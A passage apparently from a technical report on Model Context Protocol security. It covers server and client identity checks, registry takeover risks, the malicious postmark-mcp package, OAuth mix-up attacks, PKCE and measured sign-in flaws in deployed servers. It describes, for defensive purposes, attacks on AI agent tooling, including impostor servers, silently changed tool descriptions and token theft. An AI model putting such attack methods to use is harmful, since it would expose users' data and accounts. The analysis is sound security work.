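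### How far the specification is to blame

Huang and colleagues blame caller identity confusion on developers rather than on a flaw in the MCP specification. They are right about the immediate cause. The designers of a protocol can't know that adding administrators is more dangerous than reading tickets at a particular company. Web standards don't specify which of a site's pages should be restricted to administrators either.

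But the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification gives developers little direction. The November 2025 text acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommended only that developers implement "appropriate access controls". The current tools page requires servers to "implement proper access controls", but it has no rule that a server must check permission for each tool. The authorization rules mainly cover how a server should report that a token's scopes are insufficient. They let the server decide which scopes a call needs, even based on the call's inputs, so a server could require one scope for ordinary projects and another for confidential ones. The rules don't require any particular scope for any particular tool.

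A stricter specification could require every server to declare what permission each tool needs, and to refuse calls to any tool without a declaration. Developers could still declare the wrong permission, but they could no longer leave a tool open by forgetting to declare one. Since so many developers leave their servers on default settings, the lack of such a requirement probably contributes to the problem, even if it doesn't excuse building a server that lets anyone add an administrator.

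The authors also argue that MCP servers are prone to this fault because the caller's identity reaches them only through a model that can't be trusted to pass it on. That claim is too broad. When a remote server uses MCP's authorization rules, the client attaches a token to every request, so the user's identity never has to pass through the model.

The paper proposes creating a session during the protocol's opening handshake, tying it to the token, the caller and the connection, and checking each later call against it. This repair no longer fits the current protocol, which has neither the handshake nor sessions. The paper's sample code is also weak because it compares a stored identifier with a name that the client supplies.

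### State handles in place of sessions

Under the older revisions, a server could issue a session ID during the opening handshake, and the client had to send it with every later request. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, gives the example of a shopping cart that the server stored as session data. An operator running several copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or share the session data among the copies.

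Servers that need to remember something between calls now use a *state handle*. The server creates an identifier, such as a cart number, and returns it in the result of a tool call. The model then passes the identifier as an ordinary input in later calls. At the issue tracker, the engineer might draft a change to 50 tickets in one call, get back a handle, review the draft, and apply it in another call.

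If the server accepts the handle as proof of identity, anyone who obtains it can read or alter the engineer's draft. Handles can leak fairly easily because they pass through the model's conversation and may end up in a transcript or log. Someone may also guess them if the server numbers them in order. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication.

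The tools page calls a handle "a name, not a capability". Unlike Hardy's capability, it should identify the draft without giving its holder any right to use it. The security guidance recommends that the server store each draft under both the user's ID and the handle, taking the ID from the verified token and never from the client's own statement. If the intern then presents the engineer's handle, the server refuses the request. Random handles that expire are a useful extra precaution, but they don't replace the ownership check.

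A server without authentication cannot check whether a handle belongs to the user presenting it. The handle therefore works like a password, and anyone who has it can access whatever it identifies. For such servers, the tools page recommends making the handle a long random value with a limited lifetime.

Akamai, a content-delivery and security company, says the new design ends the hijacking of protocol sessions, but that developers now have to build critical security boundaries themselves. SecurityWeek reports that companies have 12 months to prepare for the new version, so older servers with session IDs will probably remain in use for some time. Those servers need the same check, and PortSwigger lists treating a session ID as proof of identity among the flaws to look for.

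### Keeping customers apart

A server that several companies share has to check who owns each record as well as who may use each tool. An employee of one company may be allowed to use the tool for reading tasks, but only to read that company's tasks.

Asana, which makes project-management software, had a failure of this kind in 2025. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the company introduced an MCP server in early May. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, Asana found a bug on 4 June that could have exposed one organization's data to MCP users in others, and took the server offline. No outside attack was involved. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files. Asana described the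 exposure as potential, so the estimate isn't a count of confirmed leaks.

*NewsBites*, a newsletter from the security training organization SANS, attributes the exposure to incompletely enforced access controls. Users could access other customers' data if it was of a type they were allowed to see. Checking permission for each tool wouldn't have prevented this, because the users were entitled to use the tools. The server needed to check that each record belonged to the caller's organization.

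Cached copies of data need the same separation. Since July 2026, MCP servers have had to label their tool lists, and some of the data they return, as public or private, which controls whether shared caches may keep a copy. If a server labels the engineer's tailored tool list as public, a cache might show it to an intern. The intern would learn some tool names but gain no rights, as long as the server checks every call. The same mistake with a confidential document could reveal its contents to another customer, and the request might never reach the server.

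Shared servers may also hold credentials for many customers. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on the German web host Mittwald, whose MCP server let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. The attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it, which give access without a password, and compromised 56 customer projects. Checking who may use which tool would have made little difference once the attacker had a customer's token, because the calls would have appeared to come from that customer.

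## How a client can verify which server it is talking to

Clients also have to check servers. Before the assistant connects to the issue tracker, the engineer would want to know whether the client has reached the right web address, who publishes the server, whether the server runs the reviewed code, and whether its tool descriptions have changed since the engineer approved them. A server can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

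### Which check answers which question

A client can verify a server's domain name through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts connections to addresses beginning with "https". The server presents a certificate for its domain and proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority, which is an outside organization, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Verifying the certificate confirms that the client has reached the domain it asked for, but not that the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles a company's can get a valid certificate for it.

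The current Model Context Protocol rules require HTTPS for every authorization server. The 492 tool servers in TrendAI's first count had no encryption, so their clients could not even confirm that they had reached the right address.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that attackers may tamper with the internet's address records to send clients to an impostor. It recommends *certificate pinning*, in which a client accepts only a certificate or key it already knows. Ordinary TLS stops most such impostors because they lack the real server's private key. Pinning also helps if an attacker tricks a certificate authority into issuing a false certificate, but the client will refuse to connect if the operator changes keys without warning. Pinning is therefore more practical for the company's own issue tracker than for servers that strangers run.

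The other three questions need different checks. Some registries, which are catalogues of servers, verify who controls the name on a listing. A publisher can sign a package so that anyone with the publisher's public key can tell whether it has changed since it was signed. A client can *pin* a version, which means installing only that version, and can store its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A publisher could also sign the tool descriptions that the model reads.

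| Check | Right web address? | Who publishes it? | Reviewed code? | Same tool descriptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate | Yes | Only who controls the domain | No | No |
| Registry name check | No | Which account or domain published the listing | No | No |
| Package signature | No | Yes, if the client knows the publisher's key | Shows only that nobody altered the package after signing | No |
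| Pinned version with a hash | No | No | Yes, if someone reviewed that version | Only for descriptions stored in the package |
| Signed tool descriptions | No | Yes, if the client knows the publisher's key | No | Yes, if the client also keeps the approved copy |

None of these checks shows what code a remote server is running, because its operator can replace the code at any time without changing the address, the certificate or the descriptions. The checks also don't prove which capabilities a server should have.

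A local server that communicates over stdio has no web address to verify, and the client knows which program it started, so that program's code matters most. *MCP-38* advises against exempting local servers from identity checks.

Kraishan (2026) says in *Same Name, Different Server* that the MCP ecosystem largely lacks signing, proof of a package's origin and automated malware review, which older package registries have spent a decade building.

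### What the official registry verifies

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others. It stores descriptions of servers and pointers to them, while their code is hosted elsewhere, for example on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, every server's name begins with a GitHub account or a web domain, and only the owner of that account or domain can publish under it. The publisher's sign-in method determines which kind of name the server gets, according to the Model Context Protocol login guide.

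The registry also checks that a listing and its package belong together. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires packages from npm and several similar sites to contain the server's registry name. This prevents publishers from listing someone else's package as their own, though they can still copy the code into a new package and list that.

The registry listing for an MCPB file, which bundles a server into a single download, must include the file's hash. The registry doesn't verify the hash, but clients check the file against it before installing. A match proves that the client has the file the publisher listed, but not that anyone has reviewed it.

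The registry's maintainers leave code scanning to the package sites and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings. They remove malware, but they tell users in their Model Context Protocol moderation policy to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry is still in preview. AI applications are supposed to use it through marketplaces, so the engineer may see the verified name only if the marketplace displays it. The registry excludes private servers, so it wouldn't list the company's issue tracker. The maintainers suggest that organizations run private registries for such servers.

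These checks can fail if the software that performs them has flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) list four flaws in the registry's code, some of them in its ownership checks. One let whoever controlled another copy of the registry reuse a publisher's login and publish under that publisher's name. The login worked at both copies because they shared an audience. GitLab reports that version 1.7.6 fixed this flaw.

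### Listings that someone else could take over

A name check shows who controls an account or domain when the server is published. Accounts and domains can change owners later, and other registries may not check ownership.

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied 67,057 entries from six registries. They collected the data in June and July 2025, before the official registry had any records. Four of the registries only link to code kept elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. These four contributed 52,539 entries, and 1,379 of their links were dead. For 212 of the dead links, the GitHub account no longer existed, so somebody else could register its name and put different code where the listing points. Another 304 entries still used an account's old name after its owner had changed it, which creates a similar risk.

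Together, that is about 1% of the entries in the four registries. The number of distinct servers is probably smaller, because several registries may list the same one. Some names may also have been unavailable at the time, since GitHub holds the name of a deleted account for 90 days and the team did not try to register any. The study found opportunities for takeover but does not report that anyone had used them. Registries lack a fairly simple check. They should regularly confirm that each link still leads to the account that submitted it, and suspend the listing if it doesn't.

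Li and Gao also looked for confusing names on npm and found 408 groups of packages that shared a base name but had different standard prefixes or suffixes, such as "-mcp" and "-mcp-server". In about four fifths of these groups, different developers maintained the packages. Much of this overlap is probably innocent, because developers building servers for the same service tend to choose similar names. But a user can't tell from the names which package, if any, comes from the service itself.

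An attacker might also get into a genuine publisher's account. One registry displayed sample settings for its servers, and the team found nine GitHub credentials that developers had posted by mistake among 5,659 of these samples. Five still worked in July 2025. A stranger with such a credential could change a genuine server's code, and the server would still pass a check of the publisher's name. When the team repeated the search after reporting the problem, it found only one credential, which had expired.

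An AI application can send a call to the wrong server even when it has identified both servers correctly. Li and Gao tested four applications with servers that offered tools of the same name. One application always called whichever tool came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other. Its maker accepted the report but classed the problem as a functional issue. If a company had two servers with a tool for posting comments, the application could post a confidential summary to the wrong one. The application needs to keep track of both the server and the tool name until it sends the call.

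### Changes after the user has approved a server

Kraishan studied how listings change over time, using all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses. Kraishan reports that 40.6% changed "silently", meaning something changed while the server's identifiers stayed the same.

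That figure overstates the problem, because it counts any rewording of a server's general description as a silent change, even a corrected typo. About nine in ten of the silently changed servers had reworded their descriptions. It is more serious when a server keeps its registry name but moves to a different host (the machine name in a web address). Kraishan found 370 servers that had done this, or 4.2%, and thinks most were routine migrations. Users and clients can't tell from the registry whether a move was a migration or a takeover, and MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server.

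The paper also overstates how quickly a user's review becomes outdated. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, and Kraishan concludes from this that a typical server had already changed on the day a user reviewed it. But Kraishan counts from the day the developer first published the server. Developers often fix mistakes right after publishing, and those early changes matter little to someone who installs the server six months later.

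Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's code scanner. Silent changes could therefore be a reason to look more closely at a server, but the result doesn't show that they caused the problems. The comparison didn't adjust for the age or size of the code, both of which the paper separately links to more warnings.

Tool descriptions are harder to track because none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. Model Context Protocol makes each version record permanent once published, but a server can still send new tool descriptions under the same version. Li and Gao found that AI applications fetched updated descriptions without validating them.

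Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that a change of host require the user's consent again. Until these changes are made, clients can record a server's host and package hash on first use and warn the user if either changes. They could do the same with tool descriptions. Clients should compare these one tool at a time, since a server may legitimately show fewer tools to a user who has lost some access rights. Host changes are rare enough to justify a warning, but users will soon ignore warnings about every reworded sentence. None of these checks help if the server was already harmful at first use.

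Signed descriptions would add protection against an attacker who takes over the server but doesn't have the publisher's signing key. They wouldn't protect against the publisher, who can also sign harmful descriptions. The client therefore needs both a valid signature and the copy that the user approved.

Pinning also blocks security fixes. For example, a company that had pinned an old version of Langflow would have kept the automatic administrator login after the developers turned it off by default. Pinning works best if someone is responsible for reviewing and installing updates.

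Openly malicious descriptions seem to be rare in public code. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations of the problem. Kraishan reports none among 14,353 servers, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it covered, which weakens this result. Both studies searched for known patterns of text and could have missed disguised instructions.

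### The postmark-mcp package

A package with a familiar name can contain harmful code, as postmark-mcp did. Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, confirmed in a security alert that somebody had impersonated it on npm. Version 1.0.16 of the package secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Postmark had no part in the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of software flaws, also identifies 1.0.16 as the version in which the package became malicious.

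Koi, the security company that discovered the harmful version, says the impersonator had copied Postmark's code from GitHub and added a single line. Koi estimates that about 300 organizations used the package and that it leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. These numbers are guesses based on 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of the downloads were in active use and counted each of those as an organization.

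The package also seems to have had less time to earn trust than some accounts suggest. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package was harmless for two days, and the harmful version was public for about nine days before OSV published its record on 26 September. Postmark, by contrast, says the impersonator built trust over 15 versions, and Koi writes of emails leaking for months.

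Most of the checks in the table would have missed this. Users who downloaded the package over TLS had reached the real npm. A signature from the impersonator would have been valid, and the code could start copying emails without any change to the tool's description. Pinning an earlier version would have protected existing users until they upgraded, but new users would have received the harmful version. Checking the publisher would have worked best. Postmark advises users to avoid any package that claims to come from it but is missing from its official documentation. A review of the changes in version 1.0.16 could also have caught the extra line.

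The impersonator later deleted the package from npm, but Koi points out that this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed. Removing a listing from a registry protects existing users only if their clients check for removals.

### How the client finds the authorization server

Even after reaching the right tool server, a client may still need to find out where the engineer should sign in. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the tool server publishes a short document that names at least one authorization server. When the tool server refuses a call that has no token, it can include the document's address in its response. Otherwise, the client looks in standard places on the tool server. If the document names several authorization servers, the client chooses one and fetches that server's description, which includes the addresses to use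 for signing in. *RFC 9728* (Jones, Hunt and Parecki) defined the format of the first document for OAuth services in general.

The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a client with no prior information about a server's sign-in arrangements can get it without a configuration file or a person pasting in a secret.

But a dishonest tool server can abuse this, because it chooses which authorization server to name. It might send the engineer to a fake copy of the company's sign-in page that collects passwords. The rules require the client to check that the authorization server's description names the same *issuer* (the web address that identifies the authorization server) as the one the client looked up. This stops a fraudulent site from claiming the company's identity in its description, but the site can still pass the check by truthfully giving its own identity.

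A dishonest server might instead name the company's real authorization server to try to get a token that works elsewhere. Other servers should reject that token when they check its audience, but this check is less reliable if the authorization server can't restrict a token to one server. Clients must also keep their credentials for each authorization server separate, so that they don't send one authorization server's credentials to another.

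For the issue tracker, the company could configure its clients to accept only the company's authorization server, regardless of which one the tool server's document lists. This isn't practical for a general-purpose assistant that connects to servers its makers don't know about. Such an assistant should at least show the user the domain of the sign-in page.

During discovery, the client fetches web addresses that the tool server supplies, so a dishonest server could also direct it to an address inside the client's own network that outsiders can't reach. This is a particular concern for clients that run in a company's data centre or cloud account. Clients should not fetch private addresses during discovery unless an administrator has allowed them.

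### Mix-up attacks and the issuer check

A client that uses several authorization servers can also mix them up. After the engineer signs in, the authorization server sends the client a short-lived code through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. In a *mix-up attack*, the company's honest server issues the code, but the client treats it as if it came from an authorization server that the attacker controls. The client sends the code to the attacker, who may be able to use it to gain the engineer's access.

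The problem is older than MCP. *RFC 9207*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, specifies an OAuth countermeasure in which the authorization server includes its issuer in the response. Tabata describes the July 2026 changes to MCP as applying established practice.

Under the July 2026 rules, the client records the expected issuer before it sends the engineer to sign in. Before sending the code anywhere, the client compares the issuer in the response with the recorded one. In the example, the client would have recorded the attacker's issuer, but the response would contain the company's, so the client would stop.

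The two values must match character for character. A harmless difference such as a trailing slash can therefore make a sign-in fail, but developers don't have to decide which differences are safe to ignore. If the values don't match, the client must not display any error message from the response, since an attacker may have written it.

The Model Context Protocol text covers four cases:

| Does the authorization server advertise that it sends its issuer? | Does the response contain an issuer? | What the client does |
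|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues without the check |

The last row is a compromise, because users of older authorization servers could no longer sign in if clients rejected every response without an issuer. While this exception remains, the company's employees get the full benefit of the issuer check only if the company's authorization server sends its issuer.

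The check also depends on where the client got the issuer it recorded. According to the official Model Context Protocol text, the check "provides no protection" if the recorded value came from an unvalidated source. An attacker may have chosen that value. Even a validated issuer can belong to a malicious authorization server. If a tool server sends the engineer to a fake sign-in page that gives its own issuer correctly, the recorded and returned values match and the sign-in goes ahead.

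### When the right server is the wrong one to trust

A correctly identified server can still be malicious. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have copied the same emails even if its developer had published it under a personal name, with a verified account and a valid signature.

An honest publisher's server can also be compromised or faulty. Mittwald's customers had connected their assistants to its real server, where the attacker read their session tokens. Asana's customers were also using the company's real server when a bug made one customer's data accessible to others. Stricter identity checks by the clients would not have prevented either incident.

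Users who can't inspect a server's code often judge it by its popularity, which is only a rough guide. Kraishan found almost no overall correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its number of scanner warnings. Popular projects tend to be larger, and larger projects had more warnings. After adjusting for the size and age of the code, the odds of a serious warning were about one-fifth as high for a project with 1,000 stars as for one with none, which is a large difference, though Kraishan calls it modest. Together, all the visible characteristics Kraishan examined explained little of the variation between servers.

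Identity checks are still worthwhile because a company can't approve particular servers or block a harmful one unless it can tell them apart. These checks determine which server receives the engineer's token, but the damage that server can do with it depends on the token's permissions.

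## How clients obtain access, and where deployed sign-in fails

An assistant that has found the right issue tracker still needs an access token before it can read ticket 412. It gets one through an OAuth sign-in, which involves the client, the engineer's browser and the company's authorization server. Each step relies on a value from an earlier step. Most sign-in flaws that researchers have found in deployed MCP servers result from a failure to check one of these values.

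### A correct sign-in

The client first identifies itself with a client ID, which the authorization server must be able to match to a name and one or more *redirect URIs*. A redirect URI is the address where the browser delivers the sign-in result. An assistant that runs in a data centre uses a web address that its maker controls, while one on a laptop usually uses a localhost address and listens there for the browser. The current Model Context Protocol rules allow only localhost and HTTPS redirect URIs.

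The client then opens the engineer's browser at the authorization server. Its request includes the client ID, the return address, the scopes and the tool server it wants a token for. The authorization server must check that the return address exactly matches one registered for that client. The engineer signs in without the assistant seeing the password, then gets a consent page that names the client. The page must also show the hostname of the return address, because the result will go there regardless of the client's displayed name.

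If the engineer agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived code. The client should have included a random value, called the *state*, in its original request, and it should discard any response that lacks it. Otherwise it might complete a sign-in that someone else began and connect the engineer's assistant to the wrong account. The client also checks the issuer at this point, to avoid mixing up two authorization servers.

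Finally, the client sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token. The client may also get a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens without another sign-in. If the client can't keep long-term secrets, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it, which limits how long a stolen copy is useful.

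| Step | What must belong together | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| The client identifies itself | The client ID, the client's name and its return addresses | Authorization server |
| The engineer consents | The engineer's approval, the named client and the return address | Authorization server, with the engineer's help |
| The code comes back | The response and the request that this client sent | Client |
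| The client exchanges the code | The code, the client that asked for it and a single use | Authorization server |
| The client calls a tool | The token and the tool server it is for | Tool server |

### How PKCE protects the code

The authorization code passes through the browser and sometimes through a local address, so another program might intercept it. *Proof Key for Code Exchange* (PKCE) makes a stolen code useless on its own by tying its exchange for an access token to the client that began the sign-in.

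Before opening the browser, the client creates a random secret, the *verifier*, and computes a *challenge* from it:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

SHA-256 is a hash function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The client sends only the challenge with its sign-in request, and the authorization server stores it alongside the code. When the client exchanges the code, it also sends the verifier. The authorization server hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the stored challenge. A thief who has seen both the code and the challenge still can't work out the verifier.

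PKCE also has an older "plain" method, in which the challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who sees the request learns the secret. Dissanayaka calls this method unacceptable in MCP. The official wording is slightly softer and requires clients to use SHA-256 "when technically capable". Clients must also refuse to sign in through an authorization server that doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

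The authorization server also has to reject any sign-in request that lacks a challenge. If it treats the challenge as optional, it may issue codes that work for whoever obtains them.

PKCE shows that the same program began and finished the sign-in, but not which program it was. An impostor that begins its own sign-in has its own verifier and passes the check. The authorization server depends on registration to identify the client, and MCP makes registration unusually difficult.

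### Why MCP strains OAuth

OAuth's designers assumed that a developer would register an app with each service in advance. The developer of a calendar app, for example, knows that the app will connect to Google and registers it there once. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the user usually chooses the server, as an August 2025 post on the protocol's blog points out. The user pastes in the server's address, and the assistant's developers and the server's operator may never have heard of each other's software.

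Many MCP clients also run on users' own machines, so they can't prove their identity with a *client secret*, the password-like value that a web service keeps on its own computers. Every user has a copy of the program, and anyone can extract a secret stored in it. Such programs are known in OAuth as *public clients*, and they have to rely on PKCE, strict matching of return addresses and an informative consent page.

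### Three ways to register a client

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that clients use an advance registration if they have one, then a client metadata document, then open dynamic registration, and ask the user to enter the details only if nothing else works.

Advance registration gives the authorization server a record of the client and who is responsible for it. It suits the company's own issue tracker and a few approved assistants. It doesn't scale to thousands of clients and thousands of servers, because someone would have to register almost every client-server pair.

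In open dynamic registration, the client sends its name, logo and return addresses to the authorization server, which immediately issues a client ID. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommended this method. It lets strangers connect without any preparation, but the authorization server can't verify what they say about themselves. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, explains that an impostor can register with the same name and logo as a legitimate app, and users of both will see the same consent screen. (CIMD stands for Client ID Metadata Document.)

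Open registration also creates many duplicate records. According to the MCP blog, one person who uses the same desktop app on a Windows computer and a Mac creates two registrations, and an administrator may see hundreds of records for a single application. Deleting old records can lock users out, because a client can't check whether its ID still works. If it doesn't, the user gets stuck on an error page at the authorization server. Parecki says that clients therefore tend to register again at every sign-in, which adds more records.

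A client that uses a client metadata document does not need to register, because the document's web address serves as its ID. When the authorization server fetches the document, it must check that the ID inside exactly matches the address and that the document lists the return address from the sign-in request. The assistant uses the same ID everywhere, and the company can approve that ID before any employee uses the assistant.

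| | Advance registration | Open dynamic registration | Client metadata document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the client's name and return addresses | A record made before the first sign-in | The client's own unverified statement | A document on a domain the developer controls |
| Client ID | One at each authorization server | Often one for every installation at every authorization server | One for the application everywhere |
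| Can a company approve the client beforehand? | Yes | Hardly, since the ID doesn't exist yet | Yes, by its web address |
| Position in the July 2026 rules | First choice where it exists | Deprecated, but still permitted | Recommended where client and server have no prior relationship |

### What metadata documents add, and what they cost

A metadata document ties the client to a domain, so the authorization server can base its decision on that domain. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the draft standard for these documents, suggests treating new or unfamiliar domains with more caution, for example by showing an extra warning to the first 100 people who authorize a client. But lookalike domains can still mislead users, as they can with server certificates. Parecki acknowledges that an authorization server that accepts every address without any policy is about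 as exposed to impostors as it was under open registration.

The document can contain a client's public key but not a shared secret, because anyone can read it. The client can use the matching private key to prove its identity when it exchanges the code. This works well for an assistant that runs on its maker's computers, and Parecki and Smith recommend it for any client that can protect a private key.

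Developers also have to keep control of the web address for as long as anyone uses the client. If the domain expires and someone else registers it, they take over the client's identity, much as a stranger could take over a server listing that points to an abandoned GitHub account. The contents at that address can also change, so it may make sense for an authorization server to request consent again if a client lists a new return address or key.

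When the authorization server fetches a document, it must refuse private network addresses, as clients should during discovery, and must not follow redirects automatically. The draft recommends reading no more than five kilobytes. The client's maker learns from each fetch that somebody is signing in, so caching the document for a while helps privacy as well as speed.

The draft is still a work in progress. Parecki and Smith published its third version, numbered 02, on 6 July 2026, but the MCP rules released later that month refer to version 00. Version 02 recommends client authentication more strongly, so a developer who reads only version 00 will miss that change.

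### Programs on the user's own machine

Metadata documents can't show which program on a laptop is asking for access. The assistant's client ID is public, so a malicious program on the engineer's laptop could present it. The authorization server would then fetch the genuine document and display the assistant's name. If the document lists a localhost return address, as documents for desktop apps generally do, the malicious program could listen there for the authorization code. PKCE wouldn't help, because the malicious program would have started the sign-in itself.

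According to the current rules, metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. Authorization servers should show an extra warning when a client has only localhost return addresses. I expect this warning to help little, since the genuine assistant triggers it too.

 Showing the return address has the same weakness here, because both programs use localhost, though it does help users notice an unfamiliar website.

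The maintainers' August 2025 post proposed *signed software statements* as a stronger check. The user would first sign in to the assistant maker's service, which would issue a short-lived signed statement about the client. The authorization server would then verify the signature. An impostor would have to break into the maker's service or get through its sign-in. On phones, the operating system can also attest that an app is genuine and link it to a web domain. Parecki says desktop systems currently do neither.

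A company can also use device-management tools to control which programs run on its laptops. These tools can't do this on unmanaged desktops, according to a plan for testing MCP products together from the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity.

This gap matters less if a malicious program can already read the engineer's database key from a plain-text file, because it then gains little by impersonating the assistant. If the laptop holds no such keys, impersonation could give the program access it would otherwise lack. Open registration has the same gap, so metadata documents don't make it worse.

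### How the Fudan team tested deployed servers

Zhou and colleagues tested how well deployed servers carry out these checks. They narrowed the 2,428 OAuth servers from their survey to 119.

| Stage | Servers removed | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth servers in the survey | – | 2,428 |
| Did not advertise open registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicates | 387 | 731 |
| Needed no authentication after all | 32 | 699 |
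| Registration address did not work | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or execution failures | 207 | 442 |
| Strict enterprise access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Sign-in finished without any user involvement | 7 | 119 |

The team tested only servers with open registration because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. It signed in with its own accounts, using a common code editor as the client, and recorded the traffic. Software checked the recordings for missing protections and tried a limited set of altered requests. The team then confirmed each result by hand and looked at the consent pages in a browser. It did not use any token to access real users' data.

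The paper sorts the flaws into nine types. Each corresponds to a missing check:

| Missing check | Servers | Share of the 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration does not restrict which return addresses an unknown client may use | 114 | 95.8% |
| The authorization server does not check that a client ID belongs to a registered client | 12 | 10.1% |
| The authorization server does not insist on PKCE with a hashed challenge | 81 | 68.1% |
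| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 | 60.5% |
| The authorization server does not match the return address strictly against the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
| The sign-in has no state value, or a predictable one | 3 | 2.5% |
| The authorization server does not cancel a code after its first use | 6 | 5.0% |
| The tool server's own sign-in to an upstream service lacks PKCE, although its client's sign-in requires it | 12 | 10.1% |
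| The tool server does not verify routing details that come back from an upstream sign-in | 7 | 5.9% |

The last two rows can apply only to the 81 servers that sign in to another service for the user.

Every tested server had at least one flaw. The paper reports 325 flaws in all, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335, and it doesn't explain the difference. Either total averages just under three per server.

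### How serious the flaws are

The finding that every server was flawed depends heavily on the first row of the table. As Parecki explains, a registration address in an open ecosystem has to accept anyone. A new web-based assistant must be able to register its own return address, and the authorization server can't tell that assistant from an impostor. The 95.8% therefore mostly measures how many servers offered open registration without extra limits, which is a weakness of the registration method more than a coding mistake. Zhou and colleagues recommend a list of permitted return addresses. This would work, but it would shut out assistants that aren't on the list.

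An impostor could still register under a trusted name and send the engineer a link to the company's genuine sign-in page. If the engineer consented, the code would go to the impostor. The engineer's best chance of noticing is the return address on the consent page, which 72 servers didn't show. The paper doesn't give the number of servers with both problems, but since 114 of the 119 had one and 72 had the other, at least 67 must have had both.

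Weak PKCE enforcement is less alarming than it may seem from the 68.1% figure. A client that follows MCP's rules always sends a challenge, so PKCE protects its ordinary sign-ins even if the authorization server doesn't strictly enforce it. The missing check matters when someone else has prepared or altered the sign-in request. It's also one of the easiest flaws to fix, because an authorization server can reject requests that lack a hashed challenge without affecting compliant clients.

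Loose matching of return addresses is a clearer error, since the rules require an exact match. Of the 28 servers with this flaw, 15 accepted a different domain, and the other 13 accepted smaller deviations. One server, which let AI tools edit and delete documents in a workspace, had this flaw and also failed to enforce PKCE, so an attacker could take over a user's account with just a stolen code.

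The team told vendors about the flaws that had a practical impact, and several vendors acknowledged or confirmed them. The team obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, including seven for unrestricted registration and one for the document server. The ninth appears to be for the customer-management server that had no authentication, so the sign-in tests probably account for eight. The paper doesn't report how many vendors have fixed their servers.

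### What the rates can be applied to

The rates describe 119 servers with open registration, so they can't be applied to all 2,428 OAuth servers. More than half of the 2,428 didn't advertise open registration and therefore probably couldn't have had the most common flaw. Zhou and colleagues selected 1,118 servers because they advertised open registration, then cited the fact that all of them did as a sign that developers default to it. The better figure is the share of all OAuth servers that advertised it, which is 46% and still makes open registration very common.

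The tested servers may also be more likely than others to allow unrestricted registration. The team had to leave out 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls, nearly three times as many as it tested. If none of those allowed unrestricted registration, the combined rate would be about 26% instead of 95.8%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on which servers outsiders could test.

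The paper reports a detection rate of 99.69% for its software, based on the one missed flaw that the researchers found. They didn't manually check everything the software passed, so it may have missed others, and the true rate could be lower. The tests also predate the July 2026 rules.

### Ordinary OAuth providers in 2022

OAuth sign-in was being implemented poorly before MCP existed. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) tested 100 public OAuth providers, mostly from the 10,000 most popular websites. On average, providers failed 20% of the tests for mandatory security requirements. Ninety-seven providers left at least one known threat completely unaddressed, and the more popular sites did no better than the rest.

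That 97% isn't directly comparable with the Fudan team's 100%, because the two studies looked for different things. Their PKCE results are easier to compare. Only 21 of the 100 providers supported PKCE in 2022, although security guidance already called for it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the same study found that 43% of the providers with PKCE could be made to accept a sign-in without its full protection. That leaves about 12 of the 100 providers that enforced it properly, compared with 38 of the 119 MCP servers (32%). The MCP servers did better, but MCP's rules make PKCE mandatory.

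MCP differs most in how clients register. None of the 100 providers supported open dynamic registration in 2022, so they could hardly have had the most common flaw found in the Fudan tests.

### Adoption of the July 2026 rules

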